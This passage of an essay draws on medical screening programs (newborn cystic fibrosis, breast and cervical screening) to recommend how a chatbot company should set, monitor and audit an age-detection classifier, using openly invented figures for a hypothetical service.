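In May 2017 California's laboratories switched to a new batch of chemicals for the blood test but kept the old cut-off. The new batch gave lower readings as summer approached, when readings are lowest anyway. Fewer samples went for DNA testing, and the program missed two affected babies within two months. Sciortino and colleagues admit that years without a change had left the team "caught off guard". The program lowered the cut-off from 67 to 63 nanograms per milliliter and has since checked the share of positives every month.

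A company can track its flag rate without knowing anyone's age. Suppose an update to the invented classifier lowers every score by a fifth of a standard deviation. The flag rate would fall from 17.8% to 14.6%, and the number of missed minors would rise from 12,000 to about 16,500. With a million accounts, a drop that large can't be chance. But the same drop could also occur if minors had fallen from 10% of users to 6%, perhaps because school had ended. To tell these causes apart, the company should run the old and new classifiers on the same accounts before the update goes live, and check a sample of the accounts whose category changes.

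An AI company could avoid a sudden drop in flags by always flagging the same share of accounts, as some cystic fibrosis programs do. Screening experts disagree about this approach, called a floating cut-off. McGarry and colleagues recommend it, citing a survey of 13 state laboratories in which programs with floating cut-offs missed 2.36% of cases, compared with 3.48% for programs with fixed ones. Sciortino and colleagues calculated that a daily floating cut-off sending the same 1.6% of samples for DNA testing would have missed 59 cases in California, compared with 36 under the fixed one. States with floating cut-offs typically send 4% to 5% of samples, which may explain much of their advantage.

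The argument against a floating cut-off is stronger for a gate, because the share of minors can really change. If it rose from 10% to 15% on the invented service and the company moved the cut-off to keep flagging 17.8% of accounts, it would miss about 26,000 minors, compared with 18,000 under a fixed cut-off. The company should keep the cut-off fixed and investigate when the flag rate changes.

### Auditing minors discovered later

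Some missed minors come to light when a parent complains or a user corrects a birth date. English breast screening has a routine for reviewing the equivalent cases, called interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next screening. The official guidance *Breast screening* (2024) reports about 9 cancers found by screening and 3 interval cancers for every 1,000 women screened. On review, about 80% of interval cancers show no sign on the earlier mammograms, 13% show a sign that most readers would have missed, and 7% show one that most would have caught.

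At least two reviewers examine the old mammogram independently before they see the images taken at diagnosis. They put the case in the worst category only if they all agree that the sign was obvious. The service records those cases as safety incidents, and *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) calls for a formal apology to the woman. Each service also reviews its interval cancers once a year to learn from them.

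A company could follow the same steps, showing two reviewers only the data that the classifier had when it cleared the account. The English guidance on reviewing the cases of women who had already had follow-up tests warns that hindsight can bias reviewers who know they are looking at cancer cases. A company can reduce that bias by mixing in accounts of proven adults with similar scores and not telling reviewers which are which. Because the reviewers will read children's conversations, the company should remove names first and limit who sees them.

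The three categories call for different responses. If the account showed no sign of a minor, perhaps because a child started using a parent's account later, a better classifier wouldn't have helped. Signs that only some reviewers notice are useful for training. An obvious sign, such as a user repeatedly giving their age as 13, points to a fault that probably affects other accounts, so the company should find the cause and search for those accounts.

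The categories also affect the measured sensitivity. In breast screening, counting all three interval cancers per 1,000 women as misses gives a sensitivity of 75% (9 of 12 cancers detected). Counting only the one-fifth of interval cancers that showed some sign on the earlier mammogram gives about 94%. A company should state which count it uses.

### Deciding in advance when to act

English cervical laboratories have to investigate when certain results fall outside a set range. For some measures, that range used to cover the middle 90% of laboratories, but only eight laboratories remain, too few for that method. According to *Cervical Screening Programme, England* (2023–24), the program is reviewing how to set the standard and for now only monitors trends. There are also too few chatbot companies to judge them against one another, so each needs fixed limits that reflect the harm an error would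 do. The limits below are invented.

| Measure | Expected | Investigate | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly flag rate, adjusted for season | 17.8% | 1 point away | 3 points away: restore the previous classifier |
| Sensitivity on accounts of known age, at each update | 88% | Below 86% | Below 84%: don't release the update |
| Late-discovered minors with obvious signs, per month | 0 | 1 | 5 with the same cause: fix it and recheck old accounts |
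| Appeals waiting more than a week | 2% | 5% | 20%: stop adding restrictions until the backlog clears |

The company should also set a limit for the yearly random check of unflagged accounts, and recompute the cut-off if the check shows that sensitivity has fallen or the share of minors has changed by more than that limit. Any other change to the cut-off should require a written reason, such as a new estimate of harm. The UK committee advises programs to expect public pressure for greater sensitivity and to have a scientific justification for their decisions. A company will face that pressure after a teenager is hurt, and pressure to lower sensitivity when adults cancel subscriptions.

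Halting a gate is more complicated than halting a screening program. If a hospital stops screening, people go back to ordinary care, but a company that halts its chatbot's gate must still give every user some version of the model, so it has to choose the fallback beforehand. For most faults, it could leave existing accounts in their current mode and restore the last working classifier. If a fault has opened the riskiest features to minors, the company should close those features to everyone who hasn't proved their age.

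### Where the analogy breaks down

Teenagers change their behavior in response to a new gate and tell one another what works, whereas tumors don't change in response to a new scanner. A gate's measured miss rate may therefore be out of date within months, while one from a medical trial can stay useful for years. The routine above could overlook this change. In the earlier example, where a quarter of minors evaded the gate, the invented service missed 9,500 more minors. Its flag rate would fall by only 0.95 percentage points, just short of the limit for an investigation, and sensitivity on the fixed test accounts wouldn't change. The random check would find the problem, so it's worth running a smaller one every few months.

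Patients can also refuse screening. The first question in England's *Cervical screening care pathway* (2025) is whether the woman opts out, and Queensland asks parents for consent before testing a newborn. A gate meant to detect minors can't offer the same choice, because the minors would opt out. It can let adults avoid prediction by proving their age at sign-up, but that is also intrusive.

The UK committee rejects any program that offers "no prospect of benefit for the individual screened". A woman who has a mammogram might benefit because she might have cancer, but an adult who uses a chatbot already knows they are an adult and can only lose from the test. On the invented service, the gate fails this criterion for 900,000 of its 1,000,000 users. The company has to justify the gate by the protection it gives other people, as a bar does when it asks customers for identification, so it has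 less excuse than a hospital for making a false alarm slow or unpleasant to resolve.

A biopsy is more conclusive than a selfie because a specialist directly examines tissue taken from the patient. A selfie yields another estimate of the user's age, and a passport may belong to someone else. But age is easier to test for in one respect, because a genuine passport in its owner's hands leaves no doubt about whether they are at least 18. A biopsy can establish that a man has cancer without showing whether it would ever have harmed him.

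Doctors also learn about many of the cancers they missed, because the patients fall ill and hospitals record the diagnosis. But most minors whom the classifier mistakes for adults will turn 18 without the company ever finding out. If the company starts discovering fewer of these mistakes, the classifier could have improved or fewer parents could be complaining, and only random checks can show which.
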